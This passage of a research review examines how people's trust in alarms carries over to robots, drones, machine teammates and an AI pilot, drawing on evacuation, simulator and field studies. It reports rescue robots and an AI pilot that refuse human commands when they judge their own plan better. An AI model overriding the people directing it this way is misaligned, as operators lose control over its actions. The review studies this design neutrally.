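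This comparison does not establish that estimating trust was useful, because the other robot never asked for help. A robot that always asked for help with hard objects would have been a better comparison. The 15-point gap is also surprisingly large. By a rough calculation from the success rates, payoffs and interruptions in the first experiment, the trust-aware robot should have gained at most about five points. Supervisors may have interrupted the other robot much more often than expected, or that robot may have been unlucky with hard objects.

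### Estimating trust without counting successes

Physiological signals might reveal changes in trust even when nobody can tell whether the machine has succeeded. In the satellite experiment, a simulated system reported whether its data showed troop movements, and participants could accept each report or review the evidence. They also chose places on a map for the satellites to scan. Each of the 12 participants used a different version of the system on each of four days. Depending on the version, the reports were right 67 or 84 per cent of the time, and the system explained its confidence in terse or natural language.

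Participants rated their trust every 45 seconds, which produced 2,304 ratings. Sensors recorded their heartbeat, breathing, skin conductance, brain activity and eye movements, while the computer logged what they clicked. The researchers calculated 680 measures from these records and the background questionnaires, and on average used about 320 of them to predict the ratings. The predictions accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in ratings from trials not used to fit the model, with a typical error of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1.

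Those trials came from people and sessions already represented in the model's training data. Some participants gave high ratings throughout and others low ones, and with only 12 people, a few questionnaire scores are enough to identify whose rating is being predicted. The model's success may therefore come in part from identifying individuals rather than detecting changes in their trust. It did worse with people who were not in the training data, and with those whose trust changed sharply from one rating to the next. A control room would need good predictions for both groups. The experiment also tested this richer measure of trust on a simple system, which did little more than issue classifications for people to accept or reject.

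Li and Zhang's rescue robots are much less like alarms. After a simulated earthquake, a participant and two robots search buildings for victims, put out fires and try to stop a gas leak. The participant can ask a robot what it is doing or send it to a building, and the robot may refuse if it considers another job more urgent. The refusal may be right even if the participant can't tell at the time, and it is not obvious how a model that counts successes and failures should score it.

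Li and Zhang instead infer trust from the commands that people and robots exchange. During practice, their model learns how each participant's commands vary with trust. One person might ask robots for their status more often when she distrusts them. During the mission, frequent status requests from her would lower the model's estimate of her trust. The robots would then follow her orders more readily, or explain their decisions to rebuild her trust.

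Sixteen students worked with these adaptive robots and with robots whose readiness to obey stayed fixed. They prevented the gas explosion in almost every mission with the adaptive robots, a significantly higher success rate than with the fixed ones, and sent fewer commands. All 16 preferred the adaptive robots, although two still wanted a manual override. Li and Zhang do not report comparing the inferred trust with participants' own ratings during the missions. The adaptive robots also offered explanations, which may have helped even if the trust estimates were inaccurate.

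## Experiments with physical robots

Participants who refuse a simulated robot's advice lose a few points at most. In a building that seems to be on fire, following a bad robot or ignoring a good one could be fatal. Experiments with physical robots can test whether people who have seen a machine fail still comply with it less when it is standing in front of them and they seem to be in danger.

### A robot guide in a smoky corridor

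Paul Robinette and four colleagues at Georgia Tech ran the best-known experiment of this kind and reported it in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, mostly college students, without telling them the purpose of the study. A hidden researcher controlled a brightly coloured robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and each volunteer followed it to a conference room. For some volunteers, the robot went into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the conference room. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

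The volunteers then closed the door, completed a survey about robots and read a magazine article. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red LEDs and pointing with white arms. It directed them to an exit at the back of the building, although exit signs marked the door they had entered through.

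All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although it had guided half of them badly a few minutes earlier. Another 16 volunteers took part in smaller tests of different failures. In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette said that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions and three left by the marked exit. That means 11 of the 16 in the smaller tests followed it.

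The only way the researchers found to stop people following the robot was to have it make mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some volunteers followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

Robinette had expected people to abandon a robot that had guided them badly, as alarm research would also suggest. But the robot had taken a wrong turn, which is a different kind of error from announcing several fires that did not exist. The smoke and the alarm also gave people independent evidence of a fire, so they needed the robot only for the route. The result is therefore evidence against the broad claim that any observed error reduces compliance, but it provides little evidence about how people respond to false alarms.

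The result also does not show that the errors left trust unchanged. When everyone follows the good robot and the bad one, we cannot tell from their behaviour whether they trusted the bad one less.

### The same choice on a screen

Simulations had given the opposite result. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, note that in their past experiments a single mistake by a robot caused a large loss of trust. They used a simulated office evacuation to test whether the robot could regain trust by apologising, promising to do better or giving people more reasons to trust it, and found that the timing of these messages mattered.

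A later virtual experiment shows how much a robot's earlier mistake can matter. Wagner's *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) describes the experiment, which he ran with Nayyar. A robot first guided online participants to a virtual meeting room, either with or without mistakes. An emergency then began, and the robot offered to guide them to an exit on the right. Some participants also saw a crowd running to the left. In one version a robot led the participant all the way, and in the other a series of robots pointed the way. The table gives the share of participants who followed.

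| What the participant had seen | One robot leads the way | Several robots point the way |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd | 45% | 2% |
| Mistake and crowd | Under 12% | 3% |

When there was no crowd, a mistake by the guide robot reduced the share of people who followed it by a fifth, from 75 to 60 per cent. When a crowd was running the other way, the same mistake reduced that share by about three-quarters. A robot's mistake thus seems to matter most when people also see a reason to go somewhere else.

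The physical experiment was too small to rule out an effect as large as the one found without a crowd. If seeing the robot fail stopped one person in five from following it, there would still be about a 1 in 18 chance that all 13 people who had seen it fail would follow it. If it stopped only one in ten, that chance would be about 1 in 4.

It is more puzzling that so many people followed the physical robot when it had made no mistakes, because it pointed instead of leading the way, and only 27 per cent of online participants followed robots that pointed. Any explanation therefore has to account for the difference between the physical and online experiments, as well as for why people still followed the robot after it made an error.

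### Why they followed

The researchers suggest that people saw the robot as an authority figure and, under time pressure, were inclined to obey it. Its label, lights and arms fit this idea, but the experiment did not vary them. A fair test would send half the volunteers a robot labelled "Mail Delivery" that pointed to the same exit. According to Lewis and colleagues, people in societies that accept large differences in power monitor authority figures less closely. If the researchers are right, more people in those societies should follow a robot that they see as an authority.

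*The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021) suggests that danger may increase overtrust, because a person who follows a robot can share the blame for a bad outcome with it. This would explain why people followed robots more readily in smoke than in on-screen experiments. The explanation seems weaker for someone alone in a corridor, who would probably worry more about getting out than about blame.

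People may also have thought that the robot had recovered. It did eventually reach the conference room, and someone who had heard that it was broken might have assumed that somebody had fixed it when they saw it lit up and pointing. Lewis and colleagues cite some evidence that only recent experience with a machine affects trust. That would fit the finding that errors during the emergency discouraged people from following the robot while earlier errors did not. But a belief that the robot had recovered cannot explain why some people followed it towards a room blocked by furniture, since the error was in front of them.

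Volunteers may also have doubted that the fire was real. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists several of the researchers' ideas: participants may have known they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the study. Disbelief alone does not explain the result, because people in the simulations also knew they were safe, and most of them refused to follow a robot that had guided them badly. Politeness and a wish to finish the study are more promising explanations, because both are probably stronger in a building with an experimenter nearby than at a computer at home, and both could lead someone towards a blocked room.

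The marked exit may also have looked worse than the researchers intended. They had put the smoke in the hallway through which the volunteers had entered, so going back that way could have meant walking into the smoke. Avoiding it was sensible even if the robot was a poor guide. Several of the virtual participants, by contrast, had a crowd to show them another way out, and far fewer of those participants followed the robot.

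Politeness and the lack of an attractive alternative could explain most of the results without any unusual trust in robots. These explanations may be wrong, and different volunteers may have had different reasons. Asking the volunteers would help only partly, because Wagner has found that people's recorded movements often conflict with what they say about their behaviour.

If people follow the robot because it looks official, a building manager could reduce overtrust by using a plainer one. That would make no difference if people follow it because the other route is full of smoke, and better information about the exits would help more.

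### What later evacuations add

People were also willing to follow a robot in a larger physical study. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm during an experiment with 112 unsuspecting people. A robot then offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit, and 95 per cent followed it. The study mainly compared individuals with groups and two approaches to guiding people, not robots with good and bad records. It is therefore good evidence that people follow robots in a staged emergency, but it does not show whether they would follow a robot that had made errors.

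Wagner describes an earlier physical test with a very different result. In a 2015 study by Boukas and colleagues, a robot guiding people during a simulated evacuation influenced only about 12 per cent of them to follow. This shows that people do not always follow a physical robot, but it is not a failed replication, because the robots and procedures differed.

It is uncertain whether a robot's physical body matters at all. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* describes a preregistered study that repeated an earlier physical evacuation experiment in a matching virtual building. A robot guided participants to a place where they read an article. A fire alarm then sounded, and the robot tried to lead them past nearby exits to a distant one. Participants' choice of exit, evacuation time and trust in the robot closely matched the results from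 the real building.

If a robot seen through a headset influences people as much as a physical robot does, a physical body is not what makes people follow it. They may follow because they feel they are in the corridor, and an online experiment on an ordinary screen gives little of that feeling. The results could also match because the instructions and social situation were similar in both versions. Running the headset study with a robot that had already made mistakes would be a cheap way to test whether the 2016 result depends on a physical setting.

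### Capability and intention

Unlike an evacuation robot, which gives people one piece of advice, a general-purpose robot does many jobs, so its users have to decide what success at one job implies about the next. In 2018, Soh and colleagues studied how trust in a robot's capabilities transfers between tasks. *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019), by Xie, Bodala and colleagues in the same group at the National University of Singapore, also examined what people think the robot is trying to achieve.

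Their study was an online survey with a simulated drone, so it provides no evidence about embodiment. Each of the 400 participants saw a drone choose between two locations, one of which often had more targets but worse weather. There were four kinds of drone, which differed in capability and boldness. Capable drones succeeded in 100 per cent of searches in clear weather, 83 per cent in rain and 66 per cent in thunderstorms, while less capable drones succeeded in 66 per cent in clear weather and none in rain or thunderstorms. Drones at each level of capability were either cautious or bold, with bold drones accepting a high chance of failure in return for more targets. Participants could let the drone choose or give up three points to take control.

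After five searches, participants rated the drone's capability and risk-taking. Capable drones received an average capability score of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.29 for the others. Bold drones scored 0.66 for risk-taking and cautious ones 0.42. People could therefore infer both qualities from a few choices and results.

Participants were less able to tell caution from competence. At the end of the survey, 22.5 per cent of people who had worked with the cautious, less capable drone described it as highly capable and cautious. When the researchers told participants that another person was steering the drone, 52.5 per cent made this mistake. A drone that takes only easy jobs succeeds more often than its ability would suggest, and people may mistake its success for skill. The same could happen with a delivery robot that avoided crowded corridors.

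Participants then decided whether to trust the drone with two new tasks, without seeing the results. Mapping required the same ability to fly and take photographs in varied weather, but the choice was between a wide, rough map and a narrow, accurate one. Fire-fighting required a new ability but again involved a choice between safer and riskier options. Xie and colleagues measured how far each rating moved from its level in the search task, so a smaller change means more of the impression carried over.

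| Impression of the drone | Change from search to mapping | Change from search to fire-fighting |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Intention (taste for risk) | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Impressions of capability carried over better to mapping, which needed the same skill, and impressions of intention carried over better to fire-fighting, which involved the same kind of risk. (One sentence in the paper gives the reverse result for intention, but the paper's figures and hypothesis agree with the table.) The differences are statistically significant but small, especially for capability (three points on a 100-point scale).

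Intention also affected whether participants handed over control. People who preferred bold choices were more willing to delegate to a drone they considered bold, and people who preferred safe choices were less willing. Capability, intention and overall trust together predicted delegation better than overall trust alone. Two users who see the same record of success can therefore make opposite decisions about delegating to a robot, which fits the National Academies committee's concern about conflicting goals.

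An alarm with one function cannot show whether trust carries over from one task to another, because people have no second task to judge. A smoke detector's low threshold reflects its designer's caution, but its owner never has to decide whether that caution would make it good at something else. If the detector could also shut off the gas, she might trust it to notice smoke but not to decide when to shut off the gas. An experimenter could then test how much of her trust in the first function carried over to the second.

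### When reliability changes

The evacuation robot failed before the emergency and then faced a single test. A robot that works all day may be reliable in the morning and unreliable in the afternoon. Lewis and colleagues distinguish steady error rates from faults. Researchers usually analyse a steady error rate with averages for a whole session, whereas faults are single events whose effects they follow over time. Most of the alarm experiments used steady error rates.

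In one study of faults that Lewis and colleagues describe, trust reached its lowest point only after six trials with continual faults, then gradually recovered even though the faults continued. In another, distrust spread from a faulty function to others controlled by the same subsystem but not to independent ones. Such selective distrust would make sense for a robot, since its route planner and lift control might both depend on its map while its speech does not. Both findings come from work on automation, so they are only predictions about robots.

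Studying such changes requires measuring trust during a run. In his 2012 dissertation on trust in robots, Munjal Desai used the area under the trust curve, which Xie and colleagues describe as combining repeated yes-or-no readings of trust over the whole interaction. This is most clearly useful when a robot's reliability drops partway through. In a hypothetical ten-minute run with one reading a minute, an operator whose robot fails early might report trust in six readings, including the last four. Another operator, whose robot fails at the end, might report trust in nine readings but not the last. A questionnaire after the run could rank the first operator's trust higher, while the area measure would rank it lower.

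Ullrich and colleagues tested a late drop in reliability with a robot that people saw only on video. They asked 110 participants to imagine leaving a cat at home with a feeding robot during a four-week safari. Each day, participants chose between a day trip, during which they could not call for help, and a dull drive to a village to check on the feeding. The robot worked without a fault until the fourth week, when it failed on three consecutive days. Participants who took the day trip on all three days lost the cat.

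Trust rose quickly during the error-free days, and participants checked less often. Demonstrations of the robot's skills and reports from other users had little or only temporary influence. The drop in checking is consistent with alarm research, in which people check less when a device's silences have been correct. The study also includes a long run of success, which drone experiments with 30 per cent error rates leave out. However, participants imagined a month in half an hour, so they may have lost patience with checking faster or more slowly than a real cat owner would.

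### Telling people that a robot is autonomous

One objection to applying alarm research to robots is that people may trust a machine differently once they believe it acts by itself. In *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust* (2025), Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues varied that belief while trying to keep the robot's behaviour the same. At a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research, 33 people met Pepper, a humanoid robot, and were asked to imagine they were checking on a friend's home. The researchers told 16 of them that Pepper was autonomous and 17 that a person was controlling it, although a person controlled it for all 33.

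Pepper asked participants to show identification, feed a cat and give it water, solve a Sudoku puzzle and dance. For the cat's water, they could show the robot a bottle of red liquid, a bottle of clear liquid labelled as diluted cleaning solution, or both. If they showed both, Pepper recommended the clear one.

People who believed that Pepper was autonomous rated its sincerity at 6.36 on average, compared with 5.16 for the other group. The groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of its reliability, capability or ethics, or in how they behaved. For example, 81 per cent of the first group and 65 per cent of the second filled the cat's bowl, but with so few people that gap could easily be chance.

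The sincerity result is fragile. Its p-value was 0.038, and Fallahi and colleagues do not report correcting for comparing four trust ratings. If there were no real effects, four independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 19 per cent of the time. The participants who believed a person was in control also saw that person adjust Pepper before each task, which may have made the robot seem less dependable. They also happened to be more conscientious than the other group.

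If the effect is real, it fits Lee and See's three grounds. Sincerity belongs with purpose, and people may reasonably hesitate to call a robot sincere when they think somebody else is speaking through it. The label gave them no new information about performance, so they had less reason to change their ratings of reliability and capability. Those ratings were still higher in the group who believed that Pepper was autonomous, by 0.49 and 0.75 points, compared with 1.20 points for sincerity. The smaller differences may be chance, but a study of 33 people is too small to rule out that people judge a machine's performance differently when they believe it is autonomous.

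### One emergency per person

None of these robot experiments varied whether the errors were false alarms or misses, the comparison that alarm research can make best. Evacuations are poorly suited to it because a staged fire surprises each volunteer only once. That yields one decision per person, while an alarm experiment can record dozens. Researchers can't measure how compliance declines over a series of false fires, because volunteers wouldn't believe the next fire was real.

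Wagner points out that volunteers could panic and get hurt if the danger is too convincing, but that an unconvincing emergency produces data of uncertain value. Ethics boards must approve the deception, and word of it can spread so fast on a campus that researchers need to finish the experiment within a few days. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) gives the difficulty of physical experiments as a reason for developing virtual ones.

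Routine work would suit a comparison of false alarms and misses better than staged emergencies, because a delivery robot can stop needlessly or miss obstacles dozens of times in an afternoon without frightening anyone. Researchers could then use virtual reality to test whether danger changes the results, and stage emergencies with artificial smoke only for the few findings that seem to depend on danger.

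## Experiments with machine teammates

Unlike staged emergencies, team experiments can include routine work. A person and a machine depend on each other to search a town or empty a house, and the machine can fail many times in an hour.

The only trust relationship in an alarm task is the participant's trust in the device. A crew of two people and a robot has six such relationships, because each member can trust the other two, and a crew of four has twelve. A robot's "trust" here is its estimate of how far it can depend on someone. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, distinguish trust in automation from mutual trust, which they credit with improving communication and adaptability. They also describe the shared mental model, a team's common understanding of its task and of who does what. The owner of a smoke detector needs almost no understanding of who does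 what.

The value of a message also changes in team experiments, because members have separate roles and often separate information, and ignoring a teammate can lower everyone's score. Messages go both ways, so a person who doubts a robot may be able to question it before deciding. Because the team shares a goal, a person who stops helping the robot also lowers her own score.

### A gunnery crew and an unresponsive robot

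A US Army simulator called Wingman has most of these features. In Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2020), *Human–Autonomy Teaming: Team Trust Metrics*, 28 cadets worked in pairs to operate an armed robotic vehicle from a simulated command vehicle, with one cadet controlling the robot's movement and the other its weapon. A retired master gunner, working for the experimenters, played the commander, and the simulation filled the two remaining crew positions. The crew shared a map, video from the robot's sensors and a list of alerts. Each pair engaged ten targets on a virtual range, five visible for 100 seconds and five for 50.

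The researchers collected questionnaires and gunnery scores, and recorded speech, facial expressions and heart rate. They had hoped to learn about trust from the crews' conversation, such as who spoke to whom, but most of it was commanders giving instructions, so they used the recordings to time how long each crew took to fire and to hit. They conclude that performance scores and questionnaires do not capture all of team trust. That may be true, but the experiment varied the time available, not the robot's reliability, so a faster heartbeat could reflect a shorter deadline as easily as a loss of trust.

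*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) offers more direct evidence on communication, from a study with physical robots. In it, 22 people each searched a space of about 200 square metres with two wheeled robots, which circled the edge until the person called them to help. In one condition, the researchers deliberately interrupted communication. One participant said, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead," after complaining that the robot had not come.

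Changes in people's trust from before to after the mission correlated with how closely their movements matched those of the robot they used most. Webb and Hunt suggest that the interruption damaged trust, and that people who had lost trust then coordinated less well with the robot. They also think moving in step may build trust. The correlation is consistent with both explanations, and with a third, that an unresponsive robot is hard to move in step with and hard to trust.

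People rarely notice when an alarm misses an event, but this finding may not extend to machines that people can call. When a robot doesn't respond to a call for help, the person notices the failure at once. Participants in the study found an unresponsive robot more frustrating when it was close by.

### Accuracy still matters

Alarm research predicts that people will trust and follow a teammate's advice less if it is often wrong. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, tested this with 28 people in an F-16 simulator, half experienced military pilots and half with almost no flying experience. Each participant commanded four uncrewed aircraft through a tablet. Every mission had five suspected air-defence sites, some real and some decoys. The aircraft combined their sensor readings into a confidence score, and a score above 80 per cent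 was a recommendation to attack. Participants could check the individual sensors before deciding, and afterwards they received a report showing whether they had been right.

Trust averaged 3.82 on a scale from 1 to 5 in the two missions with mostly accurate recommendations, and 2.37 in the two with mostly inaccurate ones. Participants also followed the recommendations more often in the accurate missions. The effect is thus in the same direction as with alarms. We can infer little from its size about better systems, because the recommendations were right about 80 per cent of the time in the accurate missions and 20 per cent in the others. In one mission all five recommendations were wrong, so a participant who noticed could have scored perfectly by doing the opposite. That participant could have rated trust very low and still found the advice useful.

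Scielzo and Lin also report that early accuracy "anchored" trust. Trust was high after missions that began well, even when the last recommendations were wrong, and low after missions that began badly, even when the last ones were right. This would conflict with Guo and Yang's Beta model, in which final trust does not depend on the order of successes and failures.

However, the scores were averages over a whole mission, and an early error lowers more of the ratings in the average than a late one does. The table applies the Beta model to a person like the hospital technician, who starts at 0.80 and gives failures three times the weight of successes.

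| Recommendations, in order | Predicted trust, average over the mission | Predicted trust at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Five right | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Three right, two wrong | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Three wrong, two right | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Five wrong | 0.44 | 0.32 |

The model gives first impressions no special weight, yet its averages fall into the same two groups that Scielzo and Lin found. Ratings from the end of each mission would better test whether first impressions last. If they do, the two mixed missions should still differ widely at the end, whereas the model predicts a gap of only 0.10.

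The order of right and wrong recommendations in two of the missions is uncertain because the paper's table and text disagree. The figures here follow the text, which fits the results much better. CAE USA, which employs both researchers, funded the study. A wrong recommendation could mean either attacking a decoy or sparing a real site, so the experiment cannot show whether false alarms and misses had different effects.

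### An AI pilot that refuses requests

*Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency* (Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, 2024) gave the machine more authority than the combat-aircraft study, in which the machine advised and the person decided. The 27 participants, most of whom had never flown, sat in a mock-up of a small aircraft while an AI pilot flew it on a sea surveillance mission. They could direct the aircraft by clicking on a map. Each person completed eight missions, covering four versions of the AI pilot with either 10 slow ships or 20 faster ones to observe.

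One version obeyed every click. Another treated clicks as requests, and when it could not comply, it displayed an alert and continued its own search. A third kept the aircraft out of range of the ships' weapons. A fourth could propose a better search pattern for the participant to accept or reject.

The version that avoided weapons used a control barrier function, a mathematical rule that limits how fast an aircraft may approach a boundary. For each ship, the software calculates

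h = (distance to the ship)² − (range of its weapons)²,

which is positive outside the dangerous zone and zero at its edge. The rule limits how fast h may fall, and the limit tightens as h approaches zero. Suppose a ship's weapons reach 3 kilometres and h may fall by at most a tenth of its value each second. At 5 kilometres, the aircraft may approach the ship at up to 160 metres a second. At 3.5 kilometres the limit is about 46, and at 3 kilometres it is zero, although the aircraft may still fly around the ship. The software picks the control input closest to the intended one that satisfies the rule for every ship.

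If the ships' positions and weapon ranges are correct and a safe course always exists, this pilot never makes the equivalent of a miss. However, it takes detours, some of which may look needless to the person on board. In interviews afterwards, participants said the protection made them trust the AI pilot much more.

Participants were most frustrated with the version that could refuse requests, and they blamed the lack of any explanation. Yet they also rated their own performance highest with this version, so they were frustrated without thinking the mission had gone badly. Its refusals, like those of the rescue robots that could refuse orders, are hard to classify as errors.

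Agbeyibor and colleagues did not vary how often the AI pilot was right or compare trust across its four versions, so this experiment does not test what alarm research predicts about accuracy. They found no significant link between overall trust and mission results. But by a rough calculation, a study of 27 people has at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.5 or larger.

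### Advice that fits the user's values

Two people may want different things from the same accurate adviser. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, in which 54 students searched a simulated town for gunmen. At each of 40 sites, a drone reported the chance of a threat, and a robot adviser recommended whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending the armoured robot took about 15 seconds, but students who went in without it lost health points if a gunman was there.

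Bhat and colleagues describe a person's values by two weights that add up to 1, one for health and one for time. In an invented example, an injury is a loss of 10 units, the delay from waiting is a loss of 3, and there is a 20 per cent chance of a gunman. For someone with a health weight of 0.8, going in alone has an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.2 × 10, or 1.6, while waiting has a loss of 0.2 × 3, or 0.6, so she should wait. For someone with a health weight of 0.4, the losses are 0.8 for going in alone and 1.8 for waiting, so he should go in. The same recommendation can therefore be wrong for one person even if it is right for someone else with the same information.

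An alarm's threshold also reflects somebody's values, but in alarm experiments researchers score each signal by whether there was a danger, which is the same for every user. Bhat and colleagues instead adapted the Beta model to count a recommendation as a success if, by the person's own weights, it served them at least as well as the alternative would have.

The adviser estimated those weights from each choice the participant made. If someone repeatedly went in alone despite a high risk, it increased its estimate of the weight they gave to time. Each participant worked with three versions of the adviser. One assumed the person shared its values. Another learned the person's values but used them only to predict trust and behaviour, and still based its recommendations on its own values. The adaptive version adopted the person's values as its own.

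In one experiment the learning started from a good estimate of what people preferred, taken from earlier participants, while in the other it started with no information about preferences. The table gives averages for each version.

| | Assumed shared values | Learned but did not adopt | Learned and adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good starting estimate: trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Good starting estimate: recommendations followed, of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
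| Good starting estimate: team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| No starting estimate: trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| No starting estimate: recommendations followed, of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| No starting estimate: team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Adopting the person's values raised trust only when the adviser did not start with a good estimate of them. With a good estimate, trust was 0.73 even for the adviser that learned nothing. This suggests that people respond to whether the adviser's values match their own, and that learning helps only when there is a mismatch to correct. When the advisers started with a good estimate, participants were less willing to rely on the adaptive one than on the one that never learned. Bhat and colleagues suspect that the adaptive adviser's small adjustments made it less predictable.

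Team performance did not differ significantly in either experiment. In the second, participants believed that they had done better with the adaptive adviser, but their scores do not clearly support this. People will readily follow an adviser that learns what they would do anyway and then recommends it, so the number of recommendations followed is a poor measure of dependence here. Designers who want better decisions as well as more trust would need to know when the person's own choices are good.

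On whether alarm findings transfer to complex autonomy, the result supports the National Academies committee's point about goals. The researchers could not have predicted trust from an adviser's error record without also knowing whose values defined an error.

### When people help the robot less

Unlike these machines, the robot in Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues (2023), *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness*, depended a good deal on the participant's help. The 54 participants played a simple computer game in which they and a robot moved 25 boxes out of a house. Either could carry a light box alone, and heavy boxes needed both. A person could also carry a medium box alone, but at a thirtieth of normal speed. Everyone played twice. For half of them, the robot in the second game was set to break eight boxes, put four in the wrong place and go for three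 in the wrong order.

Trust in the faulty robot fell from 4.15 to 1.44 on a five-point scale, while trust in the other group barely changed. The researchers also measured the participants' trustworthiness towards the robot, by asking how much confidence the robot could have had in them and by timing how quickly they answered its calls for help.

| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Own trustworthiness, robot kept working | 48.0 | 59.3 |
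| Own trustworthiness, robot failed | 45.7 | 30.6 |
| Seconds to answer a call, robot kept working | 12.1 | 7.5 |
| Seconds to answer a call, robot failed | 15.0 | 30.4 |

Participants therefore took about twice as long to help a robot that had started to fail. This resembles the cry-wolf effect, and because a call for help is a signal, as an alarm is, it is one of the clearer signs that a finding about alarms may hold for teammates. But most of the robot's failures were not needless calls. The broken boxes may have lowered people's trust in the calls too, much as people generalised from one gauge to another in the experiments on system-wide trust.

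The evidence is modest. Both effects on trustworthiness were small, each with a p-value of 0.04, and the study tested seven measures. Participants did not significantly change how often they asked the robot for help or shared a load with it. Centeio Jorge and colleagues also concede that participants may have made some choices for efficiency. Carrying light boxes first is sensible when time is limited and the robot drops things. Doing so makes a participant a less dependable teammate for the robot, but not necessarily a less cooperative one.

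Even so, a person's response in the experiment affects how well the machine works, unlike in alarm tasks with preset errors. A robot that waits 30 seconds for help with a heavy box gets less done, and its user may see the delay as another failure and help even less. A few early errors could then lower a team's performance by more than their direct effect, and laboratory estimates from alarms would leave out this additional loss.

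### Enough trust for the task

Many researchers have looked for ways to repair trust after a failure, such as apologies, explanations and promises. Webb and Hunt summarise a review of this work, which found mixed results and no clearly best method. They propose that designers aim instead for "trust satisficing", which means settling for a level of trust that is high enough for the task.

Trust satisficing is based on the observation that the trust a team needs can change even if nobody makes a mistake. In an invented example, an operator's trust in a drone is 0.7. That may be enough for mapping an empty warehouse, which requires 0.5, but too little for flying near a crowd, which requires 0.9. Someone who thinks only about repairing trust would see nothing to fix, because the drone has not failed. Under trust satisficing, the team can try to raise the operator's trust or reduce the trust required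 by giving the operator more direct control.

Webb and Hunt divide the work into three stages. Before a mission, the team surveys its members' trust, trains them on how the robot makes decisions, and agrees when control will pass from robot to person. During the mission, the robot continually estimates how much it can depend on each teammate and how much each teammate trusts it. It bases these estimates on signs such as movement, gaze and manual overrides, since pop-up questionnaires would be unwelcome in an emergency. Afterwards, the team reviews the record and simulates what would have happened if it had acted differently.

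The idea would suit supervisors of several robots, who can take control of one for a few minutes more easily than they can change their opinion of it. The risk is that "enough" trust depends on the mission, so it may exceed calibrated trust, which depends on what the machine can do. If a crowded flight requires more trust than the drone's ability justifies, raising the operator's trust would be a mistake, and only handing control to the operator would help. Webb and Hunt allow for this and include ways to lower excessive trust, but their method then needs good estimates of both the drone's ability and the operator's state of mind.

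So far they have not tested the framework as a whole. Their own main evidence is the correlation between trust and movement among the 22 people with two robots. It compares how different people changed over a whole mission, so it does not show that a robot could detect one person's trust falling from minute to minute. A fair trial would compare their method with repair after each failure and with a fixed rule that hands over control near crowds regardless of trust. If the fixed rule did as well, teams could leave out the sensors and the estimates.

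### Who is playing the machine?

Researchers sometimes have a hidden person play a machine that they cannot yet build, a method known as the Wizard of Oz. Software ran the machines in all five simulator experiments described here, although an experimenter set the accuracy of the recommendations during each mission in the combat-aircraft study. The retired gunner in the gunnery study played a human role. Among the physical robots, a researcher secretly controlled both the evacuation guide and Pepper.

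Faking an alarm hardly affects an experiment, because participants hear only a beep, whether it is recorded or comes from a real sensor. In an experiment with a machine teammate, the faked part may be what is being studied. A hidden person playing the machine understands vague requests and notices when someone is confused, so the experiment may overstate how well people would work with a real machine. That person may also treat a friendly participant better than a curt one. Scripted mistakes may not resemble a real machine's, which matters if people judge a strange error more harshly than a familiar one.

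Language models can hold a conversation themselves, so experiments have less need for a hidden person to play the machine. Webb and Hunt cite a 2023 experiment in which what people were told beforehand about a language-model chatbot influenced how trustworthy, empathetic and effective they found it. The chatbot was a conversation partner, not a teammate with its own role, but the result suggests that a teammate's reputation could affect trust before the teammate makes any errors.

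A real language model may make unplanned mistakes, at different moments for different participants. Alarm researchers avoided this problem by writing the errors in advance. One compromise would be to script the model's sensor readings instead of its replies. On chosen trials, a false reading could lead it to report that a clear corridor is blocked (a false alarm) or that a blocked one is clear (a miss). The experimenter would then control when these errors occur, and participants could still question the teammate about them.

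## Observations of systems in use

Researchers who study a machine in everyday use cannot control its errors, and they usually have no comparison group to show what people would have done without those errors. But they can study people who have worked with the machine for months or years, who may die if it fails, and who are often free to switch it off.

### Air traffic controllers and false alerts

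Alarms in everyday use offer the easiest test of whether laboratory findings transfer, because the machine stays simple while the setting and the people change. En route air traffic controllers use radar to keep aircraft a safe distance apart between airports, and their software gives a conflict alert when it predicts that two aircraft will come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined the radar tracks for 497 of these alerts at five facilities. They noted whether each alert was true, whether and how soon an aircraft changed its path, and whether the two aircraft came closer than the rules allow.

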